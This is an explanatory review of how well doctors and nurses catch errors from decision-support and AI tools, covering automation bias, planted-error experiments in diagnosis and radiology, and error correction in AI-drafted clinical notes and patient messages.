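# Can clinicians catch AI errors, and why do they resist digital decision tools?

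## What does it mean for a clinician to check an AI tool?

A decision support tool is software that gives a clinician a warning, risk score, image reading, recommendation or draft about a particular patient. Doctors and nurses see most of these tools inside the electronic health record (EHR), the software they use to keep patient records and place orders. Some tools apply rules that people wrote. Many newer ones use artificial intelligence (AI), which here mostly means software that has learned patterns from large collections of past scans, records or text. All of these tools are sometimes wrong. Hospitals mostly deal with this by leaving the decision to a clinician, who should catch a wrong output before it affects the patient. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) points out that laws and ethical guidelines around the world also call for human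 oversight of high-risk AI.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for such oversight, distinguishes monitoring, which is looking for signs that an output is wrong, from intervention, which is having the opportunity and the means to override or change it. A nurse who suspects that a warning is false but has no authority to dismiss it can monitor the tool but cannot intervene. Monitoring also requires that there be signs to find, and these differ a good deal between kinds of tools.

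### What there is to check

Drug alerts are among the tools that clinicians see most often. When a doctor enters a prescription, the software uses fixed rules to compare it with the patient's other medicines, allergies and conditions, and shows a warning if a rule matches. In the simulated system that Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) built for *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, the prescriber then had to remove the medicine or override the alert and give a reason. The alert also linked to a standard drug reference. Checking an alert is therefore fairly well defined, because the prescriber has to decide whether the rule applies to this patient. It is harder to deal with a missing alert. If the software lacks a rule, or the record lacks an allergy, the prescriber has to find the danger unprompted.

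A risk score estimates the chance that something will happen to a patient, for example that an infection will lead to sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to it. The software typically calculates the score from vital signs and laboratory results, and may send an alert when the score passes a threshold. Clinicians cannot look up the right answer, but they can check that the inputs are correct and judge whether the score fits how ill the patient looks. One patient's outcome is weak evidence of whether the score was accurate, because a score of 20% may be right even if the patient stays well.

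Image readers are programs that mark or classify possible disease on X-rays, scans and mammograms. For about 30 years, they relied on features that developers defined by hand, such as a lesion's shape, size or texture. Current programs mostly use deep learning, which derives the relevant features from large sets of example images. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024), a statement from five radiology societies, notes that radiologists may have little or no insight into how such a program reached its conclusion. They can still judge the image themselves, but how independent that judgment is depends on when they see the program's output. With a "second reader", the radiologist reads the scan unaided and then sees the program's marks, while a "concurrent reader" shows its marks from the start. A "first reader" processes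 the scan before the radiologist, who may then look mainly at what it flagged. Triage software reorders the queue of scans, so its errors can delay a reading.

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that produces text. Clinicians type questions into LLM advisers and get answers in fluent prose. Checking an answer means verifying its claims, such as whether the guideline really recommends that drug and whether the recommendation fits this patient. A study in the medical journal *JAMA* looked at what US clinicians ask OpenEvidence, a widely used LLM adviser. According to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*, 51.9% of queries concerned clinical decisions, particularly treatment and management, and 13.9% concerned diagnosis. Anupam Jena, the study's corresponding author, said that clinicians often use the service in areas where they have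 no specific expertise. A cardiologist who asks about a skin disease, for example, has less knowledge with which to spot a wrong answer.

Finally, some tools draft text that will go out under the clinician's name. An ambient scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note, and other software drafts replies to patients' messages. The clinician has to compare the draft with the patient's record or with their own memory of the visit. They can see an invented symptom in the draft, but if it leaves out one the patient mentioned, only someone who remembers it can add it.

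### How many clinicians use AI

The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) provides the most detailed recent figures for the United States. ("Augmented intelligence" is the association's term for AI.) It surveyed 1,692 physicians in January and February. Of the 1,342 who answered the question on use, 72% had brought at least one of 17 listed kinds of AI into their practice, up from 48% in 2024 and 38% in 2023.

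The association's headline figure is higher, at 81%, because it includes the 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offers. In its press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, the association wrote that 81% of physicians "use AI in their practices" and compared this with 38% in 2023, when the survey had no option for the unsure. Without the unsure group, reported use rose from 38% to 72%, which is still close to a doubling. Even this comparison needs some caution, because physicians reported their own use and the list of uses grew from 15 to 17 after the 2024 survey.

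Doctors most commonly used AI to summarize medical research and standards of care (39%, up from 13% in 2024). Such a summary isn't about a particular patient until a doctor applies it to one. Doctors also used AI for discharge instructions, care plans and progress notes (30%), chart summaries (28%), documentation of visits and billing (28%), draft replies to patients (19%) and help with diagnosis (17%). Going by these figures, an American doctor who checks AI output in 2026 is more often reviewing text than weighing a proposed diagnosis.

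Internationally, use looks lower, and nurses are behind doctors. *Clinician of the Future* (2026), a survey by the publisher Elsevier, found that 57% of doctors and 41% of nurses use AI for work. The sample was 2,065 physicians and 692 nurses from 118 countries, according to TechTarget's *Less than half of nurses are using AI, despite interest*. Usage logs avoid the weaknesses of self-report. In OpenEvidence's logs, monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, according to Harvard Medical School. The *JAMA* study covered 950,000 physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners, who had submitted 270 million queries.

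None of these counts is designed to include rule-based drug alerts, which are routine wherever doctors prescribe electronically. So the clinicians who have some decision tool to check outnumber those who use AI.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated output and give too little weight to evidence against it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts that researchers first described it in aviation and later in clinical decision support. It leads to errors of commission and errors of omission. An error of commission is acting on wrong advice, such as withholding a safe medicine because of a false alert. An error of omission is failing to act because the tool raised no warning, as when a doctor prescribes a dangerous combination of drugs that the software did not flag.

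Definitions of "commission error" vary slightly. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* uses the term only when clinicians follow wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. This definition is closer to the idea of a bias, but to apply it, researchers must establish what each clinician knew at the time. Lyell and colleagues more simply counted the safe medicines that people withheld after a false alert.

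In their experiment, 120 students in the last two years of a medical degree prescribed for nine invented patients, each of whom had one dangerous medicine on the list. The software worked properly for three patients and was absent for another three. For the remaining three, it failed to flag the dangerous medicine and raised a false alert about a safe one. The students missed the dangerous prescription in 49% of cases without software, 8% with working software and 78% with faulty software. They also withheld the safe medicine in 64% of the cases with a false alert, compared with 7% when they had no software. They had been told that alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always consult the drug reference. The percentages shouldn't be applied to a hospital ward, because the participants were students and the software failed in half the cases where they had it.

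Automation bias cannot explain the 8%, where the software raised a correct alert and the student overrode it. Rejecting a tool when it is right is called under-reliance. Over-reliance means following a tool when it is wrong, and includes errors of both commission and omission. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) is mainly about over-reliance, but it gives a medical example of under-reliance in which a doctor rejects an accurate AI diagnosis, which could lead to preventable deaths.

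Measuring how much clinicians trust a tool is not enough to detect either failure. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and stress that trust is an attitude while reliance is behaviour. A doctor may distrust a tool and still have to depend on it. The rate at which people agree with a tool is also a poor measure, because it combines agreement with correct and incorrect advice, and because a doctor who agrees may have reached the same conclusion alone. A useful measure would show whether people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. The participants in 20 of the 22 experiments were novices, so this research provides useful terms for describing clinicians' reliance on AI but less evidence about how clinicians behave.

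### Counting the four outcomes

The tool can be right or wrong, and the clinician can follow or reject it, so there are four possible outcomes. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) names them in an experiment on used-car prices, and the names fit clinical work equally well.

Let N be the number of outputs and e the share that are wrong. The detection rate, d, is the share of wrong outputs that the clinician notices and corrects. The false rejection rate, f, is the share of correct outputs that the clinician rejects. The table gives the formula for each outcome and a hypothetical example with N = 1,000, e = 5%, d = 60% and f = 10%.

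| | Clinician follows the output | Clinician rejects the output |
|---|---|---|
| **Tool is right** | Correct adherence: N·(1−e)·(1−f) = 855 | Detrimental overriding (under-reliance): N·(1−e)·f = 95 |
| **Tool is wrong** | Detrimental adherence (over-reliance): N·e·(1−d) = 20 | Corrective overriding: N·e·d = 30 |

Of the 1,000 outputs, 50 are wrong. The clinician corrects 30 of these and misses 20. The clinician also rejects 95 of the 950 correct outputs, so about three quarters of the 125 rejected outputs are correct. Counting only missed errors makes the check look like a clear success, because they fall from 50 to 20, but it leaves out the correct outputs that the clinician rejects.

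A clinician can easily bring either count to zero by letting the other rise. A clinician who rejects every output misses none of the 50 errors but discards all 950 correct outputs, and one who accepts every output does the reverse.

The overall override rate, 12.5% in the example, does not help much either. A clinician who rejected one output in eight at random would have the same rate but would miss about 44 errors instead of 20. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives a more extreme case, which reduces to three outputs, two of them correct. If a person follows two outputs and rejects one, all three decisions can be correct when the rejected output is the wrong one, but only one is correct when the person rejects a right one.

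Whether the check in the example is worthwhile depends on how much harm is done when the clinician rejects a correct output. If every such rejection led to a wrong decision, the clinician and the tool together would make 115 mistakes, more than double the 50 the tool would make alone. Often the clinician redoes the work and reaches the same answer, which only takes a few extra minutes, but sometimes a wrongful rejection means a missed cancer. In general, the check does more good than harm when e·d, multiplied by the average harm of an uncorrected error, exceeds (1−e)·f, multiplied by the average harm of a wrongful rejection. In the example, the clinician catches 30 errors and wrongly rejects 95 correct outputs, so an uncorrected error would have to be, on average, a little over three times as harmful as a wrongful rejection.

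The balance also shifts as tools improve. If the error rate falls to 1% and the clinician stays the same, missed errors fall to 4 and wrongful rejections rise slightly, to 99.

Both d and f depend on two traits of the person checking. Discrimination ability is how well they tell correct advice from incorrect, and response bias is their general tendency to accept or reject advice, whatever its quality. These terms come from signal detection theory, which describes how people pick out a signal from noise. Langer and colleagues apply the theory to oversight, and *Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies it to advice from AI. A clinician who only becomes more suspicious will catch more errors but also reject more correct outputs, so d and f rise together. To raise d without raising f, the clinician has to get better at telling correct outputs from incorrect ones.

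A change to a tool can easily affect how often people follow its advice without changing how well they tell correct advice from incorrect advice. In a study by Mishra and colleagues, some participants saw that an AI's separate assessments of a car's photographs and specifications agreed. They followed the advice more often, although the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed.

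In the model in *Beyond AI advice*, the right amount of suspicion depends on how accurate the person and the AI are relative to each other. A neutral leaning works best when they are about equally accurate. Leaning towards accepting the AI's advice helps when the AI is more accurate, but can do harm when the person is.

Real numbers for the formulas are hard to get. N has to include the times a warning tool gave no warning, or the count will miss errors of omission. An EHR can record every override, 125 in the example, but the log alone is not enough to tell which of the 125 were justified or which of the 875 accepted outputs were wrong. Someone has to establish the right answers independently. Researchers can do this by planting the errors themselves, as Lyell and colleagues did.

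## How often do clinicians catch a wrong diagnosis or recommendation?

In experiments with planted errors, clinicians have caught from a fifth to more than four fifths of the errors. Much of that variation comes from how researchers designed the experiments, so the percentages are hard to interpret without knowing the designs.

### Wrong advice from language models

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2026) reports a randomized trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to judge their output. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written patient cases, and could choose whether to consult diagnostic recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) alongside conventional reference sources. Half of the physicians got the model's recommendations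 unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

Three physicians then scored the answers without knowing who had received which advice. They scored the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps proposed. Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those whose advice included planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 8 to 20). The group given error-free advice put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the other group.

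The trial does not directly measure how often physicians caught errors, because these averages cover all six cases and everyone had sound advice in three of them. If both groups did equally well on those three, the physicians given planted errors put the right diagnosis first in about 62% of the cases where the advice was wrong. That is a much larger drop than 14 points, though they still got most of those cases right. Some of them may never have seen the errors, since only about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

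In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) asked 59 registered nurses and nine physicians to accept or reject an LLM's diagnosis and recommendation in 21 short vignettes, 11 of which contained deliberately wrong advice. The participants rejected 374 of 748 wrong recommendations (a detection rate of 50%) and 112 of 680 correct ones (a false rejection rate of 16.5%). Both rates may be slightly too high, because the researchers counted 50 missing answers as rejections.

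The participants had reason to be suspicious, because more than half of the recommendations were wrong, and after each case they learned whether the recommendation had been correct and won or lost ten points. They reported less trust in the wrong recommendations but still accepted half of them. These results call for caution, partly because the participants came from a paid online panel and nobody verified their professional credentials. The researchers also did not test whether the nurses could have diagnosed the cases on their own, so we don't know how many of the errors they had the knowledge to catch.

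*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) gives some idea of how many such mistakes would happen anyway. In this experiment, 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, using cases chosen for their difficulty. An LLM-based assistant followed each conversation and suggested diagnoses. The researchers didn't plant errors, because the assistant made enough of its own. The doctors could see the suggestions in some consultations, chosen at random, and the software hid them in the rest.

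When the assistant was wrong, doctors who could see its suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis in 56% of consultations, after adjustment, compared with 39% for doctors who could not see it. The 17-point difference could be due to chance (P = 0.09). Even if it is real, most of the agreement with wrong advice did not come from relying on the assistant, since difficult cases misled doctors and software in the same way. The assistant helped overall. Doctors had the right diagnosis in their top three in 75% of consultations when they could see its suggestions and 62% when they could not. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

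### Wrong readings of images

Two radiology experiments shaped this field before LLMs became common. *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) tested 138 radiologists and 127 physicians from internal and emergency medicine, who have less training in reading chest X-rays. Each participant diagnosed eight cases from X-rays accompanied by advice, which was wrong in two cases. Of the radiologists, 28% got both of those cases right and 28% got both wrong. Of the other physicians, 17% got both right and 42% got both wrong. The rest got one right, so radiologists reached the correct diagnosis in about 50% of the cases with wrong advice, and the other physicians in about 38%.

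In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues found a larger effect. They asked 27 radiologists to assign mammograms to categories on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps determine what care a woman needs next. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, which the radiologists believed was from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience chose the right category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the figure fell to 20% for inexperienced radiologists, 25% for moderately experienced ones and 45.5% for very experienced ones, of whom there were only five. In a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), Dratsch said that the effect on the experts was a surprise.

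Neither experiment included readings without advice, but several later ones did, including a Swedish study of middle-ear disease in children. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025) showed 21 photographs of eardrums to 181 doctors in general practice, most of them still in specialist training, and 78 medical students. Participants had 30 seconds to decide whether each eardrum was normal, had fluid behind it or was acutely infected. They then saw the same photographs in a new order, with probabilities from a made-up AI tool that gave the wrong diagnosis for three of them.

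On the three photographs the tool got wrong, accuracy fell from 41% without the tool to 25% with it. Participants had given 322 right answers unaided, and they abandoned 174 of these (54%) after seeing the tool's answer. But the photographs were also hard, and in 411 of the 585 cases where participants ended up wrong, they had already been wrong before seeing the tool's advice. On the other 18 photographs, where the tool was right, accuracy rose from 67% to 83%.

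Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, tested radiographers with the output of a real AI tool, including its mistakes. The tool had performed well on laboratory test images but was right on only 12 of 21 X-ray examinations from an Australian hospital. Each of 94 student and qualified radiographers judged three of these examinations, first unaided, then with a heatmap of the areas that influenced the tool's output, and finally with the tool's diagnosis and confidence level. The feedback generally improved accuracy, except on examinations that the tool got wrong and, among students, on those that showed disease. Participants' trust in AI fell during the study.

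In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tracked the eye movements of ten readers from Britain's NHS Breast Screening Programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers interpreted mammograms unaided and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. The 60 cases analysed included 14 cancers that the tool had missed. On those 14, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they flagged, fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the tool, according to *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* on the radiology news site AuntMinnie. They also looked at these images slightly less with the tool, making 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47. But they did better with the tool on 14 healthy cases that it had wrongly marked, correctly clearing 39% of them, compared with 21% unaided.

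Wrong advice had a smaller effect in an experiment in which six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms. The researchers changed 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues found in *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation* that the radiologists followed the altered advice in 36% of the cases where it conflicted with the correct reading.

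Experience usually helps clinicians catch wrong AI advice. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026), a scoping review, covers 13 studies that separated correct from incorrect advice, and reports that experts and more self-confident users were less likely to follow wrong advice. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues gave 20 radiology residents written breast-imaging reports with an AI estimate of cancer risk. Residents in their first three years chose the right management in 77% of cases when the estimate was sound and 45% when it was misleading. Residents in years four and five did so in 91% and 89% of cases, respectively. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*,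 false alarms from the AI tool cut the share of brain scans that inexperienced readers rated as clear from 63% to 23%. Very experienced readers rated 63% as clear with or without the tool.

A likely reason the NHS readers did so badly is the kind of error they faced. An expert can look at a false alarm and dismiss it, and a resident with a written report has all the findings in front of them. With an unmarked cancer or a missing drug alert, the clinician has to find the danger unprompted. The results in Dratsch's study partly fit this explanation, because experience made the most difference when the AI suggested too high a category.

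### The intensive-care simulation

The highest detection rate comes from *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025). The researchers put 38 intensive-care physicians in a mock ward with a patient mannequin, a chart, a monitor and a researcher playing the nurse. Each physician saw six patients with sepsis and chose doses of intravenous fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. They then saw a recommendation that was presented as an AI's but written by the researchers, and could revise their doses. Finally, they said whether they would stop the recommended treatment if a machine were about to give it automatically. Two of the six recommendations were unsafe.

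The physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. They either stopped or sought a senior opinion on 92% of the unsafe recommendations. The paper's abstract compares this 92% with the 29%, but 83% is the fairer comparison because the 29% does not include requests for a senior opinion.

The 19 physicians whose eye tracking worked fixated 37% more often on unsafe recommendations than on safe ones. They did not look at the chart or monitor more than after safe recommendations, which suggests that they could tell from the dose alone that something was wrong. The "nurse" also tried to talk the physicians out of their decision on one of the two unsafe recommendations, and succeeded only 5% of the time.

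Part of the gap between these physicians and Choudhury's nurses reflects a greater readiness to reject advice of any kind. In signal detection theory, the usual measure of discrimination, which sets this response bias aside, is

d′ = z(d) − z(f),

where d and f are again the detection and false rejection rates, and z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. For the intensive-care physicians, this gives 0.95 − (−0.55) = 1.5. For the participants in the nurse study, it gives 0 − (−0.98), or about 1.0. The physicians were better at telling safe advice from unsafe. But if they had rejected only 16.5% of the correct advice, as the nurses did, the same d′ would correspond to a detection rate of about 70% instead of 83%. The calculation is rough, because it pools different people and cases, and the two studies asked different questions.

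The rest of the gap probably comes more from the errors than from the setting. The unsafe recommendations were extreme overdoses or underdoses, and Festor and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the stopping rate. A plausible but wrong diagnosis from ChatGPT is harder to spot. Festor's physicians were also working within their own specialty, whereas Hedman's participants got only 64% of the eardrums right without help. Festor's physicians also knew that nobody had yet tested the AI on new patients as they came in.

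Two other explanations look weaker. Festor's physicians chose their own doses before seeing the AI's, which might have protected them, but Hedman's participants also answered unaided first and still abandoned half of their correct answers. The lack of time pressure might also have helped Festor's physicians, but they had about seven minutes per patient, while Qazi's had more than twelve minutes per vignette.

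### Would bad advice from a colleague do the same?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that bad information from any source misleads doctors, so the effect is not specific to automation. Gaube's experiment supports them. Human experts wrote all the advice, but half of the participants believed it came from an AI system and half believed it came from an experienced radiologist. The label made no significant difference to diagnostic accuracy. Radiologists rated the advice as poorer when it was labeled as AI, but they followed it just as much.

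Other evidence is mixed. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* describes a later experiment that used the same materials but only correct advice. Physicians were more accurate when they believed the advice came from an AI, so the label can matter, but the experiment could not show whether it makes wrong advice more persuasive. Festor and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI advice influenced final decisions more than human advice did. Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026) tested AI agents instead of clinicians in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, but they also summarize the research on people and describe the question as unsettled. They cite a finding that people penalize a machine adviser more than a human one for the same error rate.

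The objection is therefore a good reason not to treat the 14 points in Qazi's trial as a measure of deference to machines. None of Qazi's physicians received the same errors from a colleague or a textbook, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the source from that of the content. The distinction matters less for patient safety, because a hospital that relies on doctors to catch a tool's errors has a problem if they miss them, whether or not they would have believed the same errors from a colleague. Gaube and colleagues point out that the timing of advice can also differ. Physicians usually ask a colleague after their own first look at a case, while a tool may show its answer before they have formed a view and so prompt them to look for confirmation of it.

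### From planted errors to real ones

Errors were far more common in most of these experiments than they should be in a tool that a hospital has chosen to use. The share of planted errors ranged from one in seven in Hedman's study to just over half in Choudhury's. Frequent errors may make people more alert, so clinicians would catch fewer in practice. But researchers may also choose unusually convincing errors or unusually hard cases, so clinicians would catch more in practice. The experiments cannot show which effect is stronger.

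Most of the cases were also on paper or on a screen. A doctor with a real patient can repeat the examination, order a test or wait a day, and each of these is another chance to catch an error. But a real clinic also has interruptions and other patients waiting. Festor's mock ward was the most realistic setting, but the physicians there had only one task and no time pressure.

The studies by Qazi, Choudhury, Gaube, Dratsch and Dusunceli Atman had no unaided group. They show that people do worse with wrong advice than with right advice, but part of that difference comes from right advice helping them. Comparing each person's answers before and after advice avoids this problem, but people sometimes change their minds for no clear reason. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians changed 46 correct diagnoses to incorrect ones after seeing an AI's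 answer, although the AI had agreed with their original diagnosis in 33 of these cases. Those 33 cases were only about 4% of the 801 assessments where clinician and AI had agreed, so such changes are unlikely to explain why Hedman's participants abandoned 54% of their correct answers.

The average harm from a missed error also depends on how often the tool is right. In Hedman's study, accuracy rose by 16 points when the tool was right and fell by 16 when it was wrong. If those effects stayed the same at other error rates, the tool would improve accuracy overall as long as it was right more than half the time. When it is right 18 times out of 21, the expected gain is about 11 points, which matches the observed rise from 64% to 75%. The ear study with a real AI also found a net benefit. After seeing the AI's answers, clinicians corrected 384 of their initial errors and changed 46 diagnoses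 from right to wrong.

*Augmentation or erosion?* treats the evidence of harm as a "signal", meaning it comes from single studies or designs with important weaknesses. The review gives more weight to large trials in real care. In MASAI, a randomized trial of AI-supported breast screening in Sweden, sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% with standard reading by two radiologists. This is compatible with the experiments in which NHS readers did badly on cancers that the AI missed, because screening can improve overall even if the cancers the AI misses become harder for readers to find.

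The table compares the main experiments.

| Study | Participants and cases | Wrong advice | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qazi and colleagues | 44 physicians, 6 vignettes | 3 of 6 | Error-free advice | Reasoning score 14 points lower |
| Choudhury and colleagues | 59 nurses and 9 physicians, 21 vignettes | 11 of 21 | Correct advice | Rejected 50% of wrong and 16.5% of correct advice |
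| Cusacovich and colleagues | 13 family doctors, 260 simulated consultations | Tool's own errors | Hidden advice | Same wrong diagnosis in 56% with advice visible, 39% with it hidden |
| Gaube and colleagues | 265 physicians, 8 chest X-ray cases | 2 of 8 | Correct advice; AI or human label | Right in about 50% (radiologists) and 38% (others) of cases with wrong advice |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists, 40 mammograms | 12 of 40 | Correct advice | Right category in 20–46%, against about 80% |
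| Hedman and colleagues | 259 doctors and students, 21 eardrum photographs | 3 of 21 | Own unaided answers | Accuracy down from 41% to 25% |
| Rainey and colleagues | 94 radiographers and students, 3 X-ray examinations each | Tool's own errors, 9 of 21 | Own unaided answers | No benefit when the tool was wrong |
| Taib and colleagues | 10 screening readers, 60 cases | Tool's own errors, 28 of 60 | Own unaided readings | Sensitivity down from 71% to 39% on cancers the tool missed |
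| Pesapane and colleagues | 6 radiologists, 200 mammograms | 30% | Own unaided readings | Followed wrong advice in 36% of cases |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | 20 radiology residents, 15 written cases | About half | Correct risk estimates | Right management down from 77% to 45% (junior) and from 91% to 89% (senior) |
| Festor and colleagues | 38 intensive-care physicians, 6 simulated patients | 2 of 6 | Safe advice | Stopped 83% of unsafe and 29% of safe advice |

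## How often do clinicians correct errors in AI-written notes and messages?

In two small studies, clinicians corrected between a third and a little over half of the errors in AI-written drafts. Far more research measures how many errors the drafts contain, how heavily clinicians edit them and how long the editing takes, but none of those figures shows what share of the errors clinicians catch.

### Why a draft is harder to check than a diagnosis

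A clinician reviewing a clinical note has dozens of claims to check, whereas a diagnosis proposed by a tool is a single claim they can compare with their own opinion. In *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026), AI-generated notes contained an average of 36.9 separate claims, compared with 19.1 in clinicians' notes. Wrong claims usually read as fluently as correct ones.

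Some mistakes in AI-written notes are obvious. *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, an account from a Dutch-speaking cardiology clinic, describes a scribe that turned pantoprazole, a stomach medicine, into "plantenzorg" (plant care), and the heart drug nebivolol into a statement that the patient reported no fun. But after another patient had talked about their history of cancer, the draft included the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy". A hurried reader could easily miss that error because a doctor could plausibly have written the line.

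Omissions are even harder to catch, because there is nothing on the page to notice, and they seem to be common. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* cites an evaluation of nearly 13,000 AI-written sentences in which clinicians found a rate of 3.45% for omissions and 1.47% for hallucinations (statements the AI made up). *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* found that all six primary care scribes it tested made omissions.

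Even with the full transcript, software often misses omissions. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested eight ways of using an LLM to check notes against transcripts. They gave it pairs of notes, one clean and one flawed. When the flaw was an addition or an alteration, the LLM scored the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs, depending on the method. When it was an omission, the LLM did so in 50% to 63% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. An LLM doesn't get tired or bored, so the difficulty probably lies partly in the task itself.

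### Planted errors in replies to patients

Some American health systems now use an LLM to draft doctors' replies to messages that patients send through an online portal. In a simulation published in 2025, Joshua Biro and colleagues asked 20 primary care physicians to review and edit 18 drafts, four of which contained serious errors. One misspelled the name of a medicine, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth attributed a child's symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to a stomach bug.

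In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*, 20 physicians missed an average of 66.6% of the four erroneous drafts. At least 13 physicians missed each error, and only one corrected all four. Yet 90% of the physicians called the drafts trustworthy, and 75% called them safe to use.

Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* also reports that 35% to 45% of the physicians sent the faulty drafts unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least a fifth must have edited the draft but left the error in. Edits are therefore weak evidence that a physician checked the part of the draft containing the error.

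The study was small. Because all the physicians worked from drafts, it cannot show how many would have overlooked the ketoacidosis, which only five flagged, if they had written the reply themselves. A physician who hadn't kept up with the vaccination guidance might have given the same outdated advice without a draft. The misspelled medicine, by contrast, came from the draft.

### Errors in real discharge documents

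A randomized trial in a pediatric emergency department, published as a preprint in October 2026, counted the errors an LLM made in discharge documents for real patients. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026), a summary on a company blog, is the source of the figures here. The researchers randomly assigned 153 children to one of two groups. In one, staff assembled the discharge documents from standard templates. In the other, an LLM drafted them and clinicians reviewed the drafts. The researchers analyzed 117 cases, 58 of them with AI drafts.

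Clinicians edited 48 of the 58 drafts. They removed 18 of the 22 unsupported statements that the model had added (82%), but corrected only 6 of the 22 abbreviations that it had expanded wrongly (27%). Overall, they fixed 24 of the 44 errors (55%). Both rates are rough because there were so few errors of each kind, but the gap between them is too large to be explained by chance alone.

Both kinds of error were visible in the draft, so visibility can't fully explain the results. An invented symptom conflicts with what the doctor remembers of the child. A wrongly expanded abbreviation still gives a plausible medical phrase. "MS", for example, can stand for multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis (a narrowed heart valve). Doctors who know what the abbreviation meant may see the meaning they expect and not notice the wrong words. This is only a guess, because the trial did not test why doctors missed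 these errors.

The errors that remained seem to have done little harm. Families understood the documents about equally well in both groups, and reviewers rated none of the discrepancies in the 117 final records as seriously consequential. But only 58 of those records were AI-assisted, so the true rate of serious errors in such records could still be about 5%. The two detection rates also do not count omissions.

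### How many errors scribes leave for the clinician

Ambient scribes produce far more text than either of these studies covered. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-month pilot in 2024 at the University of California, Davis, in which 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes. The physicians rated 356 of the drafts for errors, usually on the day of the visit. They found omissions in 18% of these, hallucinations in 11.5%, and remarks from the visit that the scribe had wrongly included or attributed to the wrong person in 9.3%.

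Most of these errors were minor, such as omitting a supplement. But 19 drafts (5.3%) contained an error that the physician thought could cause serious harm if uncorrected. One included an instruction for a patient with ankle pain to start aspirin, which was not the plan, and another left out a CT scan the doctor had discussed. At that rate, about 400 of the pilot's 7,545 drafts would have contained such an error.

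The physicians were judging drafts of their own visits, so the count excludes any errors they missed. Without those errors, the pilot can't show what share of errors physicians catch. An outside reviewer with the recording would probably find more.

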